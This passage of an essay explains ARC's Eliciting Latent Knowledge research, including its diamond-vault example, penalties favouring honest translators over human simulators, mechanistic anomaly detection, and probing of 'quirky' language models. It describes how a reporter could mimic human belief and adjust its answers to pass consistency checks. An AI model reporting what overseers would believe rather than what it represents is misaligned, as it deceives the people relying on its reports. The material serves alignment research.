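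The counterexample is a training set whose questions don't require difficult inference. The simulator can then answer them all with a fixed amount of computation, and a big enough predictor again makes translation slower. Harder questions help only if the predictor succeeds on them and the simulator struggles. Asking for the original message behind a well-encrypted text doesn't help, for instance, because the predictor can't feasibly work it out either. Translation must also save more time on the questions than any other shortcut the simulator could take. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset that meets both conditions, and they left it for further research.

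Such a dataset would help the owner of the vault, but it wouldn't make speed part of what defines a translator. If an engineer slowed the translator down by adding a pointless loop, it would still be translating, because it would give the same answers from the same states.

### Position in the computation

The predictor computes its forecast of the video last, so a reporter that relies on this forecast seems suspicious when the diamond's fate appears earlier, or "upstream", in the computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. They also penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work.

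In the example where the screen rips an hour after the theft, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the footage will reveal the theft.

A more careful robber reverses the order:

1. He tampers with the camera so well that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens.
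2. He finds out whether he can steal the diamond undetected, and takes it only if he can.
3. The camera shows a diamond on its pedestal.

After step 1, the predictor has computed what a person will believe but not whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter could stop as soon as it finds a good argument that either the diamond is safe or a person will think so. It would then answer "yes" at step 1, while the translator would need step 2. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

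Counting the activations that a reporter reads has similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which covers a later contest with 197 proposals, describes several versions of this idea. If the reporter can choose activations as it goes, it may sometimes need fewer to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true. If the developer fixes the set in advance, the set may leave out activations that the translator needs. For example, a predictor could keep a list of claims in some internal language, and where it stores the claim about the diamond could depend on what else it noticed first.

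Position can still be a useful clue in practice. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations of one layer, to predict the labels on Alice's examples. The rules "report the correct answer" and "report what the model will output" both fit those labels, but they give different labels on Bob's examples.

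The probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer, while those on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer whose probe exceeds chance on familiar examples by at least 95% as much as the best layer's probe does. Using this rule, they trained their best type of probe only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, where it recovered 75% of the performance gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour.

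But a reporter could still read the correct answer from the last layer. A probe trained there on correct labels for Bob's examples scored about 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's examples, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing an earlier layer made it easier to train a probe that reported the correct answer, at least when the alternative was reporting the model's own output, not a prediction of human belief.

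### Dependence on one predictor's code

The next penalty, unlike those based on size, speed and position, refers to a particular predictor. Christiano and colleagues compare the translator to a dictionary. The translator might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which works only because that predictor happens to represent diamonds that way.

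Suppose an engineer swaps 0 and 1 at node 187, and adjusts every calculation that uses the node so that the predicted footage stays the same:

| Predictor | Situation | Node 38 | Node 187 | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Diamond safe | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Original | Obvious theft | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Recoded | Diamond safe | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Recoded | Obvious theft | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |

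The recoded predictor makes the same forecasts as before, but the translator now gets both cases wrong. The simulator doesn't notice the change, because it reads only the video, which is still in the same format. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter for working with too many predictors, by adding a term like

log(number of predictors that the reporter works well with)

to the penalty for size or time. A reporter works well with a predictor, roughly, if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictions.

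For example, suppose the predictor has ten hidden nodes, each holding a 0 or 1 that answers one question. The engineer can swap 0 and 1 at any combination of nodes, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 predictors with identical footage. The simulator works with all of them, so its penalty is log₂ 1,024 = 10. The full translator works only with the original, so its penalty is log₂ 1 = 0. A translator that reads three of the nodes to answer only their three questions works with the 2⁷ = 128 predictors that leave those nodes unchanged, so its penalty is 7.

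The penalty can also be understood as the information that someone who has the reporter still needs to specify the predictor. Someone with the full translator needs nothing more, because they already know how all ten nodes encode their answers, while someone with the simulator still needs ten bits to identify which of the 1,024 predictors is in use. Christiano and colleagues justify the penalty this way, arguing that a translator's parameters can do "double duty" by describing both the reporter and part of the predictor, which might make up for the translator's size.

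It is impossible to count every predictor that would work with a real reporter, so the proposed algorithm searches for a simpler predictor that would also work. It then penalizes the reporter according to how much more complex the real predictor is. The predictions must pass demanding checks. Otherwise the search will settle on a predictor that always predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will happen, which is easy to reconcile with almost any reporter.

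A human simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of one predictor and checking a few randomly chosen parts of the predictor it is attached to against that description. If they match, it simulates a person as usual; otherwise it outputs nonsense. It works with only that one predictor, so it gets the lowest possible penalty, log 1 = 0, with hardly any extra computation.

The stored description takes up parameters, so the trick requires many of them if the predictor is complicated to describe. But an enormous predictor can still have a short description. One that models the world atom by atom has a vast number of nodes, but they all obey the same few laws. The translator needs a long function to find a diamond among them, while the simulator can store the laws in few parameters.

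The penalty might still work, because the predictor also needs to know how the atoms are arranged at the start. That description includes everything the predictor knows about people, so it can't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough, though they don't consider the matter completely settled. The translator and the simulator both reveal how people answer questions, so both help equally to specify that part of the predictor.

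Two contest entrants proposed also penalising any reporter that is easy to turn into one that works with many predictors. This would catch a simulator with a removable check. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter's code could be so scrambled that removing the check would be as hard as learning to simulate a person from scratch.

### Consistency across inputs

The fifth penalty compares a reporter's answers on many inputs, including ones that nobody can label. For example, a person might find two situations with nearly the same actions and footage, where the reporter describes tampering only in the one where it is obvious. That pattern suggests that the reporter is a human simulator.

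Christiano and colleagues also give a numerical example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Usually, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that all looks well. One harmless-looking action, repeatedly accessing a certain place in memory, helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering after that action at 49%. People can see the action but don't understand it, so they still put the chance at 1%.

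After this action, the predictor expects the footage to show a diamond about half the time. A person who sees such footage considers tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations, so the simulator divides the 50% between them:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond defended | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | About 6% |

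The simulator's answers make tampering and defence look like strong alternatives, because a person who can explain the footage with one doesn't need the other. Penalising such correlations would favour the translator.

To get round the consistency penalty, a reporter can start with the simulator's answers and adjust them to remove suspicious correlations. This requires identifying where people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor many times could do this but would be slow, so the reporter might use a much smaller model instead. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the labeller's net, a model only twice the size of her net might find enough of her errors with little extra computation. The reporter could even overcorrect and appear more consistent than the translator. Christiano and colleagues call their general case against this penalty far from watertight, and think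 some other consistency check might succeed.

One contest entry made the comparison between similar situations more precise. In its example, a robber takes 1 second to put a false screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator suddenly switches from "no" to "yes". So the entrant proposed penalising a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state changes only slightly. But if the predictor represents the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" is a slight change that reverses the facts, so the translator's answers should be the ones that jump.

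Consistency is also the feature that would persuade Quine least, since all his rival translation manuals are consistent. Christiano and colleagues were more excited by the idea of comparing the *reasons* why two reporters' answers are consistent.

| Feature of the reporter | Why the translator should score better | Counterexample | Relation to translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small size | It needs only a function for each concept, not the labeller's whole net | A very large predictor, which needs long functions | Correlate |
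| Short running time | It reuses the predictor's inference | Training questions that are easy to answer by simulation | Correlate |
| Reading early variables | The diamond's fate comes before the video | A robber whose tampering settles what people will believe before he decides to steal | Correlate |
| Working with few predictors | It relies on one predictor's internal code | A simulator that memorises a predictor with a short description | The count is a correlate, but using the code may be a constituent |
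| Consistent answers across inputs | It reports one underlying picture | A simulator that adjusts its answers to pass the checks | At most a requirement, which false reports can also meet |

### Using a code and translating it

Dependence on the predictor's code is the feature closest to what "translating" means. If a reporter would give the same answers however the predictor represented diamonds, it isn't translating, just as the linguist who wrote "Rabbit" without listening wasn't translating.

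The number of predictors is a poor measure of this dependence, though. A reporter could have dictionaries for a thousand different codes, identify which code a predictor uses, and then apply the matching dictionary. It would translate all thousand predictors, yet its penalty would be higher than that of the simulator with the memorised predictor, which translates none. The memorising simulator needs the right code to answer sensibly, but given that code, its answers depend only on the actions and the footage.

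A developer could therefore ask for answers that change with the predictor's state even when the video stays the same. Several contest entries rewarded something like this, and the Alignment Research Center found a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would change with the state without reporting anything about it.

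Even a reporter that really reads the predictor's code may read the wrong part of it. To forecast footage with people in it, the predictor needs a good model of how people behave. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter could plausibly reuse this model instead of building its own. Such a reporter would break if an engineer recoded the predictor's model of people. It might be translating that part of the predictor accurately, but it would still tell the owner what a person would say about the diamond.

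Using the predictor's code looks necessary for translation but not sufficient. The answers also have to depend on the code in the right way, with "no" for the states that represent a missing diamond, and none of the penalties specifies which states those are. In the small vault with the window, the "diamond" and "view to come" manuals both read d₁ and both fail if an engineer swaps its 0 and 1. Requiring dependence on the code therefore rules out the human simulator, which reads v, but doesn't favour either manual.

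## How could heuristic arguments tell two mechanisms apart?

Even if a human simulator adjusts its answers until they pass every consistency check, its answers are consistent for a different reason than the direct translator's are. In an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues suggested examining why answers are consistent as well as whether they are.

To use this idea, a developer needs a definition of "reason" that a computer can apply to a network. Christiano calls the idea the 2021 report's top candidate for a solution in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. He says the Center had since moved almost entirely to working on it.

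The 2022 post shifts the question from how two reporters differ to why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond. Usually the predictor does so because it represents a diamond on a pedestal, but after undetectable tampering it does so because it represents a false image reaching the camera. If the owner could tell whether a forecast has the usual reason, he could reject plans whose forecasts do not, without anyone translating the predictor's states into English. This method would contain no translation manual, so Quine could not offer a rival manual. But it would rely on facts about the inside of the predictor, and if those facts distinguish a real diamond from a convincing fake, a defender of the direct translator could use them against the perverse manual.

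### What counts as a reason

We can explain a predictor's forecast by saying that training pushed the predictor to match real footage, and that real diamonds stay where people put them. Christiano calls this a teleological explanation. A mechanistic explanation shows why the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and its inputs produce this forecast. He wants a mechanistic explanation because the weights determine what the network does, however it came to have them.

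The mechanistic explanation of why the image of a diamond stays the same depends on the predictor. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object that keeps its properties by default. A more detailed one might represent only atoms and light, and then the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off an unchanging arrangement of atoms. Christiano is looking for a heuristic argument, which is weaker than a proof. He doesn't expect anyone to prove from the weights of such a network that diamonds stay put.

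Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, build heuristic arguments on one rule: treat two quantities as independent until somebody gives a reason to link them. For quantities X and Y, this means assuming that the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

They credit the rule to the mathematician Terence Tao. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that Tao used the rule to argue for the ABC conjecture in number theory, and that Erdős and Ulam gave a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, more than twenty years before anyone proved it.

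A vault with two sensors shows how the rule works. One sensor is a camera and the other is a pressure plate under the diamond. Let D be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't, and suppose that each sensor reports D plus some noise of its own:

camera = D + N₁
plate = D + N₂

The covariance of the two readings measures how much they rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If we know nothing about how the readings arise, we presume they are independent and estimate their covariance as 0.

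An argument that cites the shared cause D changes this estimate. The product of the readings is

(D + N₁)(D + N₂) = D² + D × N₂ + N₁ × D + N₁ × N₂

Nobody has given a reason to link the noise in one sensor with the diamond or with the noise in the other. The rule therefore still applies to the last three terms, and they add nothing to the covariance. What remains is E[D²] − E[D]², which is the variance of D:

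Cov(camera, plate) = Var(D)

If the diamond is there in 90% of cases, Var(D) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This estimate can change again, because a further fact can overturn a heuristic argument, though not a valid proof. Suppose we learn that both sensors share a power supply whose fluctuations, U, affect both readings. The estimate then becomes Var(D) + Var(U).

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, write G(Y | π) for the estimate of a quantity Y that a hypothetical algorithm G would produce from an argument π. G estimates the sensors' covariance as 0 with no argument, and as Var(D) with the argument about D. They propose that a good G should not be able to predict its own errors. The estimate Var(D) may be too low because G has been given no argument about the power supply, but the argument about D shouldn't already imply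 that it is too low. The 2022 paper left open the problem of finding a G that accepts all the sound arguments of this kind and none of the spurious ones.

Anyone could also calculate the covariance from a month of sensor recordings, but the result would be 0.09 whether the readings agreed because of the diamond or because of the power supply. The heuristic argument has to be based on one cause or the other, so heuristic arguments might help to tell mechanisms apart. Daniel Filan, interviewing Xu on the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced heuristic arguments as "a way of formalizing, essentially, what a mechanism is".

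### Finding a cause that nobody has labelled

In the vault example, D was easy to cite because the equations already contained it. *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Paul Christiano, 2022) works through a case where people don't know what they are looking for. Scientists observe the Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps. In fact this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they don't know what it consists of.

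They train a model that reproduces the pattern, then search for a heuristic argument about the model's workings that predicts the pattern. Assuming that all the cells are independent gives the wrong answer, 0.0001%. A better argument is based on an arrangement of five cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps if nothing gets in its way. The chance of this arrangement appearing at the start is about 0.004% per cell, and it takes 100 steps to travel 25 squares. This argument raises the estimate to about 0.004%.

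The estimate is still less than half the true figure, but the argument provides a test for any new case. A glider caused the pattern if the five cells appeared and nothing blocked them; otherwise, the pattern was a coincidence or had some other cause. The scientists could apply this test automatically, without understanding what the five cells are. Christiano was only tentatively optimistic that more complicated heuristic arguments would allow such a test.

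### Accepting a forecast for the usual reason

The procedure that uses these arguments is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this looks for inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves look harmless. The Alignment Research Center proposed to do this for the vault in four steps:

1. Collect trusted situations in which the camera shows a diamond and the diamond is really there. Find a heuristic argument that explains why the predictor so often forecasts a diamond in them.
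2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of this effect that tampering and other bad reasons could account for.
3. Divide the argument into separate mechanisms. Call a selection of them "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the effect on the trusted data.
4. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, find the plausibly good selection that explains this forecast least well. If it leaves the forecast unexplained, reject the plan.

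The owner doesn't know which mechanisms are bad, but he knows that together they explain less than ε of the effect. A selection that leaves them all out is therefore still plausibly good, so if he checks every plausibly good selection, he will check that one.

The table gives invented figures for ε = 0.5%. Tampering has a small share because the predictor may assign it a small probability, even though none of the trusted cases involved it.

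| Why the camera shows a diamond | Share of the effect when the trusted data include many robberies | Rejected? | Share of the effect when they include hardly any | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97.0% | No | 99.8% | No |
| A defence stops the thief | 2.9% | No | 0.1% | Yes |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Yes | 0.1% | Yes |

When the trusted data include many robberies, a selection that leaves out tampering still covers 99.9% of the effect. That makes it plausibly good, so the owner rejects any plan that relies on tampering. A selection that leaves out the defence covers only 97.1%, which is too little to be plausibly good, so the owner accepts a successful defence.

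The owner needs only one judgment about the world, that tampering was rare when he collected the data. The rest is calculation, which doesn't require him to know that a certain mechanism is "tampering".

The standard is very demanding. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom replica. The usual explanation for why the atoms stay in place is that small disturbances can't dislodge them. That explanation doesn't cover the swap, which was an enormous disturbance that happened to leave an identical arrangement behind. Christiano suggests that if a diamond goes on appearing for the usual reason, we could define what the robber did as "not stealing the diamond". He applies the same reasoning to an atomic replica of a strawberry, which the method would not count as a strawberry. He first thought this was a bug, but became convinced that it was right because he would not want an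 AI to transport him by killing him and assembling a copy elsewhere.

The procedure also depends on how the argument is divided into mechanisms. Suppose the clock in new footage reads 03:17:42, a time that hardly ever occurs in the trusted data. Someone could split the usual explanation into one part for diamonds that stay put at 03:17:42 and another for diamonds that stay put at all other times. The second part alone would explain nearly all the trusted cases but not the new one, so the owner would reject a good plan. Since every input has some rare feature, he would have to reject every plan.

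Christiano suggested two solutions that he thought were plausible, but had not shown that either works. The argument that diamonds stay put never uses the time on the clock, so it could count as explaining the new case whatever the clock reads. Or the owner could begin with a single argument that doesn't mention the clock, and allow only selections from its parts. A Quinean will point out that these divisions aren't marked in the network's weights, and that dividing the argument differently can change which cases share a mechanism.

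### When the alarm sounds for a good defence

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. If the trusted data contain hardly any robberies, a successful defence is as unusual as tampering, and the owner has to reject both. He wanted an AI that could protect the diamond in ways nobody had thought of, but the procedure would flag each new way just as it would flag a false image.

Christiano sees no way to fix this with only one sensor. The image usually results from a chain of events in which nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it is safe, so it shows up on camera. The owner cares only about the middle event, the diamond being safe, but a single sensor at the end of the chain gives him no way to pick it out. The small vault has the same problem, since the only evidence there is the view through the window.

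A second sensor might help. Add a term T to the earlier equations for the effect of a robber who tampers with both sensors:

camera = D + T + N₁
plate = D + T + N₂
Cov(camera, plate) = Var(D) + Var(T)

Tampering is rare in the trusted data, so Var(T) makes up less than ε of the covariance, and a plausibly good selection may leave it out. The Alignment Research Center adds the condition that, in the new case, the selection must separately explain the camera's reading and the plate's reading. The owner then looks for a selection that meets this condition but doesn't explain why the two readings agree.

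If a clever defence saved the diamond, any selection that explains the camera's reading has to include the facts that the defence kept the diamond safe and that a safe diamond shows up on camera. To explain the covariance in the trusted data, it also has to include Var(D), the fact that the diamond's presence makes the sensors agree. Together these facts explain the agreement in the new case, so the owner can't find a selection that leaves it unexplained, and he accepts the plan.

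If a robber tampered with both sensors, the owner can find a selection of facts that leaves the sensors' agreement unexplained. The selection can include the facts that the robber changed the camera's reading and the plate's, but leave out Var(T), the fact that his tampering makes the two agree. The owner then rejects the plan.

In effect, the method traces the causes of both readings backwards to look for the latest one they share. For an undisturbed diamond and a defended one, that cause is the diamond being safe. Earlier causes don't matter, so a new kind of defence doesn't affect the result.

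It isn't clear what this proposal means by explaining the covariance in one new case, since covariance describes how two readings vary over many cases. Christiano thought this might make sense for some simple kinds of argument, but the Center had mostly put the proposal aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work. The proposal also leaves open whether the sensors' shared cause is the diamond or anything that looks and weighs like one, because a fake of the right weight would affect both sensors too.

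### A hard case from number theory

The procedure also assumes that a computer can tell two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time whenever they differ. Christiano tests this assumption on prime numbers in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022).

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without looking for its divisors. It picks a random whole number a below n, raises a to the power n, and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and nearly all other numbers fail for most choices of a. For example, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails with a = 2.

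But 561 passes for every a, although 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The explanation starts from a theorem of Fermat's. If p is a prime that doesn't divide a, then a to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, and so does a to the power of any multiple of p − 1. For n = 561, the number n − 1 is 560, and 560 is a multiple of p − 1 for all three of its prime factors:

- **p = 3:** 560 = 280 × 2
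- **p = 11:** 560 = 56 × 10
- **p = 17:** 560 = 35 × 16

So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that doesn't divide a. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0. Therefore a⁵⁶¹ − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561.

Mathematicians call numbers like 561 Carmichael numbers. A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself, so p − 1 and n − 1 are the same number. But 561 passes by a different mechanism, because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16.

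Passing the test corresponds to the vault's camera showing a diamond, primes to safe diamonds, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Someone who tests numbers at random will hardly ever find a Carmichael number. But if she searches for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, she may well find one. Searching for vault plans that produce good footage can turn up tampering in the same way.

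A better test exists. The Miller–Rabin test starts from a to the power n − 1 and keeps halving the exponent. With n = 561 and a = 2, this gives:

| Exponent | 560 | 280 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder when 2 to that power is divided by 561 | 1 | 1 | 67 |

Halving the exponent takes a square root, so 67² should leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and it does, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. A prime that divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) must divide either x − 1 or x + 1, so if 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560. Since 67 is neither, 561 isn't prime. In this case the calculation also gives its factors, since 67 − 1 shares the factor 33 with 561 and 67 + 1 shares the factor 17.

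A computer can quickly distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, and Christiano knew of no clear example of two mechanisms that nobody can distinguish efficiently. But he worried about how anyone would find the better test. Training might produce a network that uses the Fermat test, and he saw no obvious way to turn that test automatically into Miller–Rabin. Mathematicians themselves lacked the stronger tests for a long time, and he dates them to the 1970s. A general method for finding such tests would have to discover something new about prime numbers without being given any information about numbers.

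In late 2022 he guessed that there was "maybe a 20% chance" of a usable theorem. The theorem would have to state precisely the claim that all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable, and it would have to be true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. Nobody had managed to state such a theorem, but a 20% chance was enough for him to keep looking.

If no efficient test exists in the vault, other approaches fail as well. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) points out that even perfect labels for every situation wouldn't help, because training can't produce a reporter that makes a distinction no efficient computation can make. The owner would need something else, such as sensors so hard to fool that guarding the diamond is easier.

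### From mechanism to knowledge

Christiano thinks a predictor in this position could reasonably be said not to "know" whether the sensors are showing the truth. His answer to a reader's objection suggests a link between mechanisms and what a model knows. He claimed, roughly, that if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour in training also applies to a new input, then the model doesn't know that anything odd is happening on that input.

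The reader objected that no possible case could refute this. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of its forecast still applies. But if the predictor knows the diamond is unsafe, the usual explanation doesn't apply. On this view, the method succeeds only because it defines knowledge as whatever the method can detect.

Christiano denied that the claim was a definition. He said that people could look for counterexamples in which they intuitively judge that a model knows the difference between two mechanisms, but no heuristic argument separates them. They could also look, without appealing to knowledge, for a model that training has led to carry out a complex plan of tampering that no heuristic argument separates from ordinary behaviour, which is the case he ultimately cares about. If somebody makes the method work, researchers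 could try it on real networks, for instance by planting a hidden trigger in a model and checking whether the method detects when it fires.

This is a good answer to the charge that nothing could refute the claim, but it helps less with translation. The search for cases where a model intuitively "knows" something relies on judgments about what its states represent, and Quine would ask what makes those judgments correct. The search for tampering plans doesn't need such judgments, but the owner could use its results to reject plans without settling whether the predictor's state means "the diamond is gone".

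The claim also lets us conclude only that a model doesn't know something odd is happening, never that it does. A number usually passes the Fermat test because it's prime. The number 561 passes for a different reason, but nobody would conclude that the test knows 561 isn't prime, since it goes through the same steps as for a prime and ends with the same result. Someone who has seen only primes pass might translate "pass" as "prime", but nothing in the test favours this over "prime or Carmichael number". So two cases can have different mechanisms without any difference in what the system represents. A difference that favours one translation of the predictor's states would have to appear in the states themselves.

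Christiano thinks a real predictor would probably not be like this. If it related to human faces the way the Fermat test relates to primes, he says, it would have an extremely tenuous grasp of what a face is. He suggests that the AI systems people worry about may have a richer, more mechanical understanding of what they predict, and that researchers could try to define this kind of understanding and then check for it.

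### What the research has achieved

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center divided its plan into three tasks: define what a heuristic argument is, find arguments that explain important behaviour, and check whether a given argument explains a given instance of the behaviour. Christiano thought finding the arguments was the main technical risk, and expected significant progress on the other two tasks within six months.

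Checking instances would distinguish a real diamond from a fake, but this task has advanced least. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Alignment Research Center researcher Michael Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He says he can't explain how it would work and doesn't think his colleagues can either, though many of them still believe it is possible. Winer speaks only for himself, but the center's other recent posts are also mostly about estimation, and it has launched a public contest to improve its estimation algorithms.

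The work on estimation grew out of heuristic arguments and follows a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which the talk *Low probability estimation* also covers. People usually estimate a network's average behavior by running it on many random inputs. According to this conjecture, a method that works from the network's structure can always do at least as well, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones already tried.

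In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for one kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to every result. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks the averages, the covariances and, at higher settings, finer features called higher-order cumulants. The calculation for the camera and the plate was a small example of the same kind of reasoning.

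They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth with layers n units wide, the algorithm can reach high accuracy about n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. In experiments on networks 256 units wide, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, these versions did worse than sampling at the highest setting. The algorithm was especially good at rare events. With about as much computation as sampling needs for 5,695 inputs, its error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would usually miss altogether.

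These networks had random weights, and their inputs came from a known bell-curve distribution. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only for such networks and that trained ones remain a key challenge. The result supports the idea that we can predict a network's behaviour from its structure, but it doesn't test whether we could find a representation of a diamond, because an untrained network hasn't learned one.

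Explaining a trained network may also require more than its finished weights. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer could learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could find its mechanisms by reading the weights. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms, whereas in 2022 Christiano thought an explanation could start from the weights alone. But a scrambled mechanism would still exist, so Quine would count this as underdetermination.

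Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a chance of about 10% that it will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding good explanations of neural networks is tractable, and says the Center can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He still believes explanations would let developers train models according to the causes of what people observe, as the 2022 posts proposed. But the Center has spent little time on this use of explanations recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding them at all.

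In the discussion below the post, a reader asked what an explanation of a chess-playing network would look like. Christiano answered that it would give a lower estimate of the network's chance of winning in games where the network isn't trying to win, without ever including the claim that the network isn't trying. Similarly, the owner of the vault could ask how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong, and the estimate should rise if the predictor represents a theft. This estimate would be very useful to him, and he could get it without anyone translating the predictor's states.

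This approach doesn't cover a theft that no investigation would reveal. Christiano says that handling such a theft requires philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of people's observations as well as the observations themselves. He hopes to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain regularities in those observations. He has some thoughts about why this should work, but says they are "far from a complete story".

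## Can interpretability show that a reporter reads the model's state?

Researchers can look inside a trained network before they have a complete theory of explanations. Several groups have already attached reporters to language models and tried to find out where the reporters' answers come from. Their work is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

A language model is a predictor that forecasts words instead of video. People can read the text it receives, just as the vault's owner can watch the video. A reporter could therefore pass many tests the way the human simulator does, by working out each answer from the text and ignoring whatever else the predictor has computed. An experiment has to rule this out before its results can count as evidence about the predictor's state.

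### Probes

The simplest reporter is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of one layer's activations, h₁ to hₙ:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Training sets the weights and the constant b so that the score is high when the labelled answer is "yes" and low when it is "no". The network itself doesn't change. In the difference-in-means method, the weights are the average activations on true statements minus the average activations on false ones.

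A probe that takes a weighted sum of a network's activations can do very little reasoning of its own, so if it can tell correct additions from incorrect ones, the network has presumably done the arithmetic. This makes the "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob, a useful test. When the prompt names Alice, the model should call "23 + 45 = 68" true. When it names Bob, the model should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in "23 + 45 = 78". Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's examples and tested them on Bob's questions of every difficulty. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour, so the network usually still represented the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

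A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million probes with random weights and found that reasonably accurate ones were fairly common. When they trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, difference-in-means probes and ordinary trained probes did about equally well, recovering 69% and 68% of the gap. But intervening on the difference-in-means probes' directions affected the model's answers far more than intervening on the ordinary probes' directions did, so the network relied much more on what the difference-in-means probes read.

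The same experiment included a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. The researchers recorded the probes' scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, and flagged any question whose pattern of scores was unusually far from the average. The best detectors scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Bob's name appears in every one of his prompts, so a detector could have separated the questions using the name alone. However, the detectors did worst on the three datasets where the model had not learned to behave very differently for Bob, which suggests that they also picked up the change in behaviour. This method can detect that something is unusual, but it can't identify what the model represents.

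### The fixed-video test

A probe only observes. Activation patching changes a network while it runs, to find out which internal states the later layers use:

1. Run the network on one input and save the activations at a chosen place.
2. Run it on another input, and overwrite the activations at that place with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the computation continue, and compare the output with what this input normally produces.

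Patching would let the vault's owner test his reporter directly. An engineer starts with a plan that leaves the diamond safe, and both reporters answer "yes" when asked whether it is safe. She changes the predictor's state from "diamond present" to "diamond gone", keeps the predicted video the same, and asks again. The direct translator should now answer "no", while the human simulator should still answer "yes". If she instead leaves the state alone and swaps in footage of an empty pedestal, only the human simulator should change its answer.

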